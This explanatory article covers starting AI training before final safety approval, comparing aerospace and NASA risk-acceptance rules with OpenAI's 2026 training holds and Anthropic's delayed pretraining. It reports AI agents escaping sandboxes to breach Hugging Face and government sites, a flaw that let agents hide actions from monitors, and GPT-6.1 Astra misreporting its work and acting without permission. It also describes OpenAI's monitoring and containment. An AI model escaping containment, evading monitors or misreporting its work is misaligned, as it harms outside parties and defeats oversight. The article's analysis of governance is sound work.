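# Starting AI training or deployment before final safety sign-off: formal acceptance of financial risk

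## What it means to start work at risk

An at-risk start is work that a company begins before the final safety approval, knowing that it will bear the loss if the approval never comes. It may have to scrap what it has built, with no compensation for the money or time spent. Aircraft manufacturers, builders and vaccine makers all do this in some form. They do it to save time. The work and the safety review run side by side, so if the approval comes, the company is weeks or years ahead of where it would have been had it waited.

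AI developers, the companies that train large general-purpose models, have the same reason to want it. A training run ties up expensive computing, and waiting for a safety decision costs money. No AI developer appears to have published a waiver that accepts the financial loss in writing so that work can start early. Much of the answer to whether a developer could do this therefore has to come from other industries and from examining what AI work can do before anyone has approved it.

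### A part that enters production early

AS9100, the quality standard for aviation, space and defense manufacturing, contains a small, ordinary example of starting work at risk. The International Aerospace Quality Group (IAQG), a body of companies from those industries, prepared the standard, and SAE International publishes the American edition. IAQG's *Standards Register* (2026) still listed the 2016 revision as current in February, and Quality Austria's *What Aviation Suppliers Need to Know Now* (2026), posted in August, gave late 2026 or early 2027 as the publication date for its successor.

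A manufacturer has to verify the parts it buys, for instance by inspecting them, testing them or checking the supplier's paperwork. If parts go into production before these checks are complete, clause 8.4.2 of SAE International's *Quality Management Systems* (2016) requires the manufacturer to identify and record them, so that it can recall and replace them if they turn out not to meet requirements. Suppose a factory receives two hundred brackets and the laboratory needs another fortnight to confirm the alloy. The factory can fit the brackets now if it records which bracket went into which assembly, so that mechanics can remove them if the laboratory reports the wrong alloy.

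Clause 8.5.1(q) applies the same rule to products that move on to a later step of production, so a manufacturer can continue production before finishing its checks if it keeps good records. But under clause 8.6, it may not release a product to the customer until it has completed the planned checks, unless a relevant authority and, where applicable, the customer approve.

These clauses ensure that the factory can undo the work, but none of them mentions money. The purchase contract presumably determines who pays to undo the work. The example therefore covers only the physical half of an at-risk start.

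The same standard has a different rule for work that no later inspection can check. Heat treatment is the usual example, since a finished part can look perfect and still be too brittle. The manufacturer therefore has to set criteria for approving the process, approve the equipment and qualify the people before the work starts.

Spaceflight adds a hard limit because hardware can't be recalled after launch. *Space and Launch Requirements Addendum to AS9100D Quality Management Systems* (Morehead, Tran and Binondo, 2018) explains that the US Air Force's space procurement center imposes stricter quality rules partly because nobody can repair a vehicle in orbit. Its revision history also records a milder limit from 2014, which let a contractor postpone inspecting incoming items, but not past the supplier's warranty period. That looks like a rule about who pays, since missing the warranty date costs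 the contractor money but doesn't endanger the mission as a defect missed before launch can.

### Sign-off, waivers and the risk that remains

A gate is a point in the work that nobody may pass without approval. Final safety sign-off is the decision, by whoever holds the authority, that a stage of work may go ahead because its risks are acceptably low. NASA's safety policy, for example, provides for formal acceptance of the case that crew safety is within the agency's "risk posture" (the level of risk it has decided to tolerate) or is on track to be. It allows for being on track because early in a project nobody can show that a spacecraft is safe, only that the work is progressing towards that.

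In many industries, whoever signs bases the decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is safe enough in a given setting. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide it into objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. The developer has the burden of proof, since reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until persuaded otherwise. OpenAI has its own guidelines for safety cases. Critics think the method can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well it works.

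Residual risk is the risk that remains once safety measures are in place, and it is never zero. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the system has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. A system just below that threshold would pass, and the person who approved it would have accepted the remaining risk.

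Risk acceptance is the recorded decision to proceed despite a stated risk, made by a named person with the authority to make it. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) has the most detailed rules for it. One individual, never a committee, answers for each acceptance. The manager records the reasons, assumptions and criteria, and when someone must recheck the assumptions. For a safety risk, the justification must include a finding that NASA has done everything practical to remove or reduce it. Specialists in safety, engineering and health then state whether the case is sound, whether the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and whether the risk is acceptable. If they do not concur, the decision goes up a level.

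A waiver is written permission to depart from a stated requirement, within stated limits. NASA's guidance on its software rules reserves the word for requirements already under formal control and calls permission granted earlier a "deviation", but the difference matters little here. A waiver can be a decision about danger even when it looks like paperwork about a rule. NASA therefore treats any waiver that affects safety as a risk acceptance, even if nobody filed it as one. It does the same when a project cancels a test it had promised to run.

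An at-risk start waives the requirement that approval come before work. Approval is still needed, the standard for it has not changed, and the authority can still refuse it after work has begun.

### Whose loss is it?

Financial risk is the chance that the developer loses money, time or the work itself. Safety risk is the chance of harm to people, property or systems, including harm to outsiders who never accepted the risk. Engineering management has long separated the two. NASA, for example, lists cost and schedule as different domains of risk from safety. Buhl and colleagues make the same distinction for AI by excluding companies' own legal, financial and reputational risks from their definition of risks to society.

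A company can accept financial risk because the money it stands to lose is its own. Its shareholders and lenders may lose money too, but they invested knowing that ventures can fail. A stranger whose hospital loses its computer network did not agree to take any such risk.

Agencies that expose people to danger have had to decide who can consent for them. An earlier edition of NASA's safety policy required the people taking the risk to volunteer and someone in their supervisory chain to agree. Under the current rules, the official spokespersons for the astronauts or pilots and their supervisors must formally consent for them, and the NASA Administrator consents for the general public. The Administrator at least holds public office, although the value of this consent is open to doubt because nobody asks the public. A chief executive can accept financial risk for a company but has no comparable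 standing to accept danger for people outside it. Only a legislature or a regulator could have that standing, if anyone does.

Formally accepting the financial risk of starting early does not resolve the safety risk, and in practice the same early start can carry both. Suppose a developer begins a training run early, fails to get approval and deletes the model. The computing bill is a financial loss, which the developer has covered. But if thieves copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) halfway through the run, deletion no longer removes the danger, which was always more serious than the financial loss.

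Money already spent can also sway the reviewers who decide on sign-off. Once a company has put a large sum into a run, they know that refusing means writing that sum off. This sunk-cost pressure can lead them to look for reasons to approve, which can turn a purely financial risk into a safety risk without anyone breaking a rule.

### Three things that look like an at-risk start

An authority can approve one part of the work, as when a building office permits the foundations before it has approved the rest of the house. The foundations are then properly approved, but they are also an at-risk start on the house, because the owner could lose the money spent on them if the house never gets its permit. In AI, a board might approve a small trial run and leave the full-sized run for later. Ordering chips for the full run before the board approves it would then be at risk in this sense, though the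 trial would not.

Approval with conditions is also easy to confuse with an early start. In a conditional approval, a regulator or board has examined the case and decided that the risk is acceptable as long as certain limits hold. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, the safety case allows for a stated amount of later improvement in the system, and the developer must write a new case once the system goes beyond it. In an at-risk start, nobody has yet decided whether the risk is acceptable, so a company that reports "conditional approval" when it started during an open review is claiming a decision that hasn't been made.

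Ignoring the gate can look identical from outside to starting work at risk, with the same machines running the same job. The difference is that work started at risk has permission from someone with authority, given before the work began, with limits and a plan in case sign-off is refused. A factory that fits untested brackets without recording them has not taken a calculated risk under clause 8.4.2, because it no longer knows which brackets to remove. A waiver written after the event has the same defect.

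### Where a sign-off could sit in AI work

Buhl and colleagues treat designing, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development, and releasing a system to users or applying it to real tasks as deployment. They write mainly about deployment, but note that a safety case could also inform the decision to start a training run. Dividing the work into finer stages is more useful for placing gates, and the placement below is largely inference.

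Developers buy chips, data-center space and electricity early, before the model exists, so a safety sign-off at that stage could cover only the plan. If the plan fails, the developer can often use the machines for something else or sell them.

Preparing data means collecting and filtering what the model will learn from. The developer makes safety decisions at this stage, such as whether to leave out material on chemical and biological weapons. A gate could come when the developer finalizes the data set, since changing the data after training may mean training the model again.

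Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Before it starts, a safety case has to rest on forecasts, such as those based on what smaller models could do. Once it is under way, the developer can test saved copies of the unfinished model, so sign-offs could happen at the start and at intervals. The model also becomes worth stealing at some point during pretraining, and nobody can predict exactly when.

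In a reinforcement learning (RL) run, a model is trained by acting, often with software tools, and receiving rewards for the results. Its actions take effect immediately, so if the tools reach outside systems, the run can cause harm before a sign-off at the end could prevent it. The sign-off fits more naturally before the run, where it would cover the tools, the network connections and the means of stopping the run.

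Evaluation has to start before the sign-off on release because it produces much of the evidence for that decision. Some tests still need separate approval, because a developer that wants to know whether a model can break into computers has to let it try on some system.

Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff or systems use the model, before or without public release. The model does real work at this stage, perhaps with access to the company's code, and a sign-off could come before the first such use. Public release exposes everyone else to the model's risks. A developer that serves the model from its own computers can withdraw it later, though it cannot undo what users have already done with it. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot take them back, which puts it in the same position as the launch crew.

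There is disagreement about how many of these gates should exist. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize AI safety cases that assess a system mainly at deployment. They argue by comparison that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that test planes not crashing is only part of the argument for their safety. This supports having earlier gates. But Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the argument into pieces, such as a separate safety case for pretraining, because choices at one stage alter the risks at another. A developer can address both points by keeping one safety case from design to retirement and presenting an updated version at each gate.

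If no approval is required before training, a developer that trains first and decides on release later risks its money but needs no waiver. It needs one only if a regulator or the developer itself has required approval before training begins. It then matters a great deal what harm the unapproved work could do in the meantime. A bad bracket in a half-built wing cannot hurt a passenger while the wing is in the factory, and the manufacturer has until delivery to find it. Any industry that allows an early start is assuming that its unapproved work will likewise do no harm before approval, and that assumption can be wrong.

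## OpenAI's holds on frontier training in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped from a closed computing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. OpenAI traces the attack to a research model that it had begun to train by reinforcement learning in May or June and did not plan to release. The model harmed Hugging Face while OpenAI was still developing it, and Hugging Face had no say in whether the training went ahead.

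Outside organizations other than Hugging Face were also affected. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number does not measure how serious each incident was, and some of the agents may have been in everyday use by staff rather than in training.

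Between July and October, OpenAI stopped parts of its most advanced work several times and restarted them each time. These restarts are a good place to look for an at-risk start by an AI developer, if there has been one, because OpenAI had to decide which work could go ahead while it was still making the rest safe.

### What OpenAI's policy required of training

OpenAI already had a rule about safeguards during training in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on severe harm, which covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model has Critical capability if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must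 then have sufficient safeguards during development as well. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the rule for Critical models applies "irrespective of deployment plans", so OpenAI cannot avoid it by keeping a model in-house.

Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

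The rule for Critical models requires safeguards during training, but OpenAI finds out whether a model has reached the threshold largely by testing it, which it can do only after at least some training. If OpenAI's earlier forecast of the model's capabilities was too low, some of the training that needed safeguards will have happened without them.

### The stops of July and August

OpenAI's first pause that summer concerned internal deployment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company had let some staff use. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A developer that relies on a sign-off before internal use should expect to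 miss some problems in the same way.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI imposed a much broader hold. In its research clusters, it halted frontier model inference (running a model to produce output) for any job that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. This affected training as well as testing, because a reinforcement learning run depends on the model's output.

OpenAI separately paused internal work on Astra, a model it was preparing for release, until that work met stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Pausing without proof that Astra had crossed the threshold was the sensible way to apply the rule when the test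 results were unclear. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company also told the US government voluntarily.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to check the models' behavior and its safeguards.

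Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety. That is true only if the earlier withdrawal of the long-running model does not count as a pause in development. Fortune also reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to a pause once a model reached Critical. OpenAI's own explanations differ slightly. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, but in September it presented the RL pause as a commitment it had put into action after that incident. The difference matters for predicting the next pause because a threshold in a written policy binds a company more firmly than its reaction to an incident.

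### One workload at a time

OpenAI lifted the July stop in stages. It first restored a more limited and secure way for models to execute code, which it says it did fairly quickly. It then reviewed each workload (a separate computing job, such as a training run or a set of tests) to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes first.

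According to the August post, the changes require stronger isolation between any job that executes model-written code and the machines around it. OpenAI also separated risky jobs from the internet so that one compromised component should not give a model access to the outside or to other internal networks. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing permissions, and began using its own models to attack the boundaries in simulation. The strictest requirements apply to all work with Astra and all cyber-related work, including work with models built for cybersecurity.

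On August 18, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first (alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend). This order makes sense because the safety work produces evidence that the other jobs need before they can resume. But safety tests on a dangerous model can be dangerous too, so these jobs had to meet the same security standard as the rest.

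Jobs that resumed also had to run under new monitoring. OpenAI had previously monitored mainly internal deployment and frontier RL runs, not every training run or other job that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, another of its models. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

The monitoring begins with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions, its visible reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security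 and research teams. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last rule is the most useful for anyone designing an early start, because it makes stopping the default. A team still arguing after half an hour has to pause the job, even if most members think nothing is wrong.

An hour might still pass between the first sign of trouble and the stop. OpenAI tested whether that would be fast enough by replaying the record of the Hugging Face attack through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI tested the system on the same incident that had prompted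 the expansion, and another attack might take only minutes.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between jobs. If a model uses 1,000 hours of computing to produce its attempts in a training run, the monitors would need about another 200. That figure leaves out the engineering work and the delay, which OpenAI describes as a major setback to its research. Monitoring protects outsiders as well as the company's investment, so a company that starts early to save money should resist the temptation to economize on it.

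### The September pause and its end

On September 20, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet despite the new controls. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today. This response was well within OpenAI's limits, but the model had already reached the internet.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Outsiders could not tell from that wording which safeguards would be enough. NPR also reported that OpenAI had disclosed that agents had entered government websites without authorization.

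On October 1, after an 11-day pause, OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference of its frontier models, according to the company statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Singh dates the breach to September 2 in the Reuters report *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. But IT之家 dates it to September 20 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a later OpenAI post, and only that date fits an 11-day pause.

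During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes (the closed environments in which models run), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. This assurance is fairly modest because it doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice.

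On October 22, when training had been running for three weeks, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified the fixes.

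### A finished candidate that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, with that month's pause still in force, OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the Astra model released less than a month before. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told NPR that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior.

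thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter post that quotes Jain's interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, has more detail. In tests GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said that this model was not one of those whose training it had paused the week before.

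The refused approval left OpenAI with a model that it had paid to train but could not sell. However, the company hoped to run further reinforcement learning (RL) on the same base model (the product of pretraining) for later versions of GPT-6. If pretraining was the largest expense, as it usually is, much of the investment was still usable. A developer estimating its financial risk should therefore consider at which stage the sign-off might fail. Bad behavior picked up in a late RL run may waste only the money spent on that run, whereas a fault in the pretraining data could force the developer to start again.

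OpenAI resisted sunk-cost pressure here, although this was not a hard test. It already had the earlier Astra on the market, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. A company is more likely to give in to that pressure when customers would love the flawed model.

### What OpenAI wants to see before a training run

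On September 29, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that cover only RL training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

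The technical part of the guidelines has three layers: alignment, containment and monitoring. Alignment begins with training, where a developer should avoid rewarding a model for cheating. OpenAI suggests checking training data with agents and by hand, adjusting the automated graders to penalize exploits, and studying earlier runs for signs of trouble. The developer should also set thresholds that block the work, and measure whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, because a model that does may behave well only for the test. The graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because rewarding or punishing that reasoning could teach the model to hide what it was doing from the people who read it.

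To test containment, OpenAI recommends attacking the sandboxes, the research systems around them and every service that the model could reach during training. The attackers should include checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) from frontier runs, "subject to a safety analysis". The checkpoints best suited to testing a run's containment come from the run itself, so some training has to happen before the strongest evidence exists. This is an argument for approving a run in steps. Records of what agents did should be kept in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

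The monitoring should run live and miss as little as possible, even if that means more false alarms. OpenAI also proposes a priority alert that calls a person on duty and automatically pauses the affected run before it causes harm. This goes beyond the August arrangement, which gave people up to half an hour to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the run.

The guidelines also have an organizational part, in which, according to thezvi, OpenAI wants dissents before a run in the form of pre-mortems, where people imagine that the project has already failed and write down how it happened. A written dissent shows later whether somebody foresaw the problem, but it does not stop a run by itself. NASA's rules for accepting risk are stronger on this point, because a specialist's refusal to concur sends the decision up a level.

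The guidelines name three people to approve a run: the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This makes clear who is accountable for the decision, but two of the three lead research, and all of them work for the company that wants the model. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff so that one level of management does not hold all the authority.

OpenAI also wants to be able to pause a training run and roll it back, with technical controls for doing so. Rolling back a run means returning to a checkpoint from before the model learned the unwanted behavior. This is the closest thing in the guidelines to a reversal plan, but it doesn't undo harm the model has already done to others. For example, Hugging Face would still have had to clean up its breach even if OpenAI had restored a checkpoint from before July.

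The remaining items cover audits, a full account of residual risk, escalation as incidents become more severe, investigation and public disclosure. thezvi thinks the list would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice if the company carried it out, but doubts that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants an attempted breach to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He is right, because a failed escape attempt is important evidence about a model's alignment and means the developer is relying on containment alone.

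### Reviews between stages

By November OpenAI had extended its approach beyond RL. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on November 18, divides the work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's alignment, so it relies mostly on containment and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees start using a model, it may have access to the wider internet and the company's internal messages and code, as IT之家 reported. Containment then offers less protection, and OpenAI has to depend more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A mistake about alignment therefore starts to matter most at the review between research and internal deployment.

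OpenAI has also built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop further output from models in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. It works from the shared computing infrastructure, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch. A pause rule needs a means of carrying it out, which the August post had left open and the Control Room provides. The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, though, and most of the delay is likely to come before that.

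It is less clear who makes the final decision at these reviews. According to the November post, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review OpenAI's determinations, and the board committee oversees them. That wording allows a review that the group never sees. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its separate policy for complying with Californian and European law, does not resolve this, because it applies to models that the company has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

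On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's part involves six people working inside OpenAI for four months and publishing two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The published terms have the assessors examine and report, but don't give them the power to refuse a run.

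### Partial approval or an at-risk start?

The research runs of May and June do not appear to have been at-risk starts. OpenAI's policy required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and the company has not described these runs as exceptions to any other approval requirement. The harm at Hugging Face is evidence that the runs should have required sign-off, but not evidence of how well a waiver would have worked.

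The August restart was a partial approval. OpenAI assessed each workload and resumed only those that passed. It kept its largest RL run on hold while it ran smaller jobs and gathered more evidence. With an at-risk start, it could have launched that run while still testing the new safeguards and promised to delete the model if the tests went badly. Waiting cost money, but deleting the model would not have undone an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

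OpenAI still risked losing any money it spent preparing the large run, for example on reserving computers, if the evidence came out badly. It takes the same risk with every model it trains before it knows whether it will approve the release, including GPT-6.1 Astra. None of this required a waiver, because OpenAI did not need release approval before training.

The restart on October 1 is harder to classify, because it depends on who has the authority to sign off. OpenAI has that authority itself. It decided that its repairs were good enough and resumed training, so by its own rules the work had approval. If METR or Redwood had held the authority, training would have resumed at risk, because their verification was still outstanding. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved OpenAI's guardrails. thezvi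 was unsure whether the case had merit.

Under the guidelines, OpenAI now approves RL runs while it is still working out what a safety case for one should contain. Such a run would be an at-risk start if OpenAI required a complete safety case. As long as a complete case is only an aspiration, approvers can accept a weaker argument and record the run as approved. The absence of any waiver so far may be partly because OpenAI has no fixed standard that would require one.

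Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, objects that OpenAI seems to treat its RL training as something that must happen, with incidents kept as low as possible. He thinks a developer should train this way only if it can guarantee that it will not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. thezvi would accept some expected interference if the possible damage were well within OpenAI's means and OpenAI actually paid for it, but not if the damage could be unbounded. This is the best argument for treating a safety risk as a financial one, and it is reasonable for small, repairable harms, since companies already pay for accidental damage to their neighbors. But someone has to know in advance how large the damage could be. OpenAI did not foresee the July attack, and any estimate it made in June would presumably have been too low.

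InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of December 1, says that OpenAI described its pause as a competitive disadvantage it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Anthropic, a rival developer, said that its own six-week delay to pretraining was unrelated to any safety incident.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, now propose common standards that would require developers to prove their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. Requiring this proof before the dangerous capability exists would address the timing problem in the Preparedness Framework. The standards would also create the first shared requirement that a developer might want to waive.

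The proposal depends on measuring how close a model is to the limit. OpenAI favors combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the company has left open who would enforce the limits.

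## Anthropic's pause commitment and its delayed pretraining

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once had a written rule that required it to stop training if its safeguards were not ready. It dropped the rule in February 2026, which removed any need for a waiver to train before the safeguards were ready. In November, it announced that it had delayed a large training run anyway to improve its safeguards first.

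### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, an internal policy on catastrophic risks from its models, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

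Anthropic's old pledge to pause depended only on its own safeguards, but the new version also depends on how far behind its rivals are, which Anthropic cannot control and can only estimate. The new version no longer requires a pause when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety.

The title of Semafor's report indicates that Anthropic's reason was to avoid slowing its development. Later in the year, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely.

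In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post about the essay, RogerDearnaley put illustrative numbers on this reasoning. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic alone stopped, a good outcome would become less likely, even though a 20% chance of disaster is alarming. The argument is valid if the numbers are right, but every developer can make the same argument about itself. It is also an argument against dropping out of the race, and a delay of a few weeks need not mean dropping out.

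Critics of version 3.0 were more worried about who would judge Anthropic's safety arguments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument for its decisions but also decides what counts as one. He thinks a company can always convince itself if the decision matters enough. He has some sympathy for the view that nobody can list every red line in advance, but thinks it is a bad sign if a developer cannot name any. In his reading, almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain.

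Version 3.0 relies heavily on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic publishes goals for its safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal that the company set in February. By January 1, 2027, it wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that would match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It reported success in October.

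That was a specific goal with a test attached, so it was better than a general promise to improve. But Anthropic wrote the goal and compared the results itself, and the goal's wording doesn't require a training run to wait until the goal is met. Anthropic can also change its goals, and although it keeps a public record that lets outsiders see the changes, they can't prevent them.

### The hold on pretraining

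In the passage of his November 30 essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision.

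The delay will last at least six weeks. Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. The story says only that "the company" will judge that progress, and press accounts do not name an individual who will make the decision. They describe the work under way but give no measurable standard for ending it.

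Much of that work concerns theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Staff have also repaired over 18,000 security weaknesses inside the company's own networks and software, and Anthropic is swapping outside programs for ones it writes itself. On alignment, it is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments. Before using major new algorithms in training, it also assesses their safety and how easily people can monitor the resulting models.

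Small-scale internal research and development continues during the hold, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, says the release pause will last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic had released two new models on November 9, so this pause had cost it little by the end of the month.

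Anthropic had stopped work for safety reasons before. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. That pause, like OpenAI's holds, came after something had gone wrong. The pretraining delay came before the run began, when it was much easier to say no because Anthropic had no half-trained model to write off.

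### What six weeks cost

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest American rival, or about a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese developer.

Those weeks may also represent more progress than they used to. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost progress would equal about twelve weeks of progress in 2025. This probably overestimates the loss, because Anthropic delayed only pretraining and continued other research.

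The cost of the delay is hard to know. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for the later stages of training. If so, the delay would be part of the normal cycle and would cost very little. Jacob Young replied that if Anthropic was using the announcement as cover to keep racing, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

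Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic had already disclosed the postponement in late October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and described it as a step to protect its model weights from theft. A company can be sued over a misleading prospectus, so the disclosure would be stronger evidence than an essay. It would show that Anthropic had changed its plans before November 30, but not how many computers stood idle.

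Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, less than two weeks after the listing. The rise is an imperfect measure of what investors thought of the delay, since they may already have known about it from the prospectus. Amodei also wrote that Claude was speeding up Anthropic's development of its own software, and Mynavi News connects that remark to a fall in the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies the same day.

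The staff costs are easier to see. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others. Starting the run in November would not have avoided these costs, because Anthropic would still have needed those employees for the safety work.

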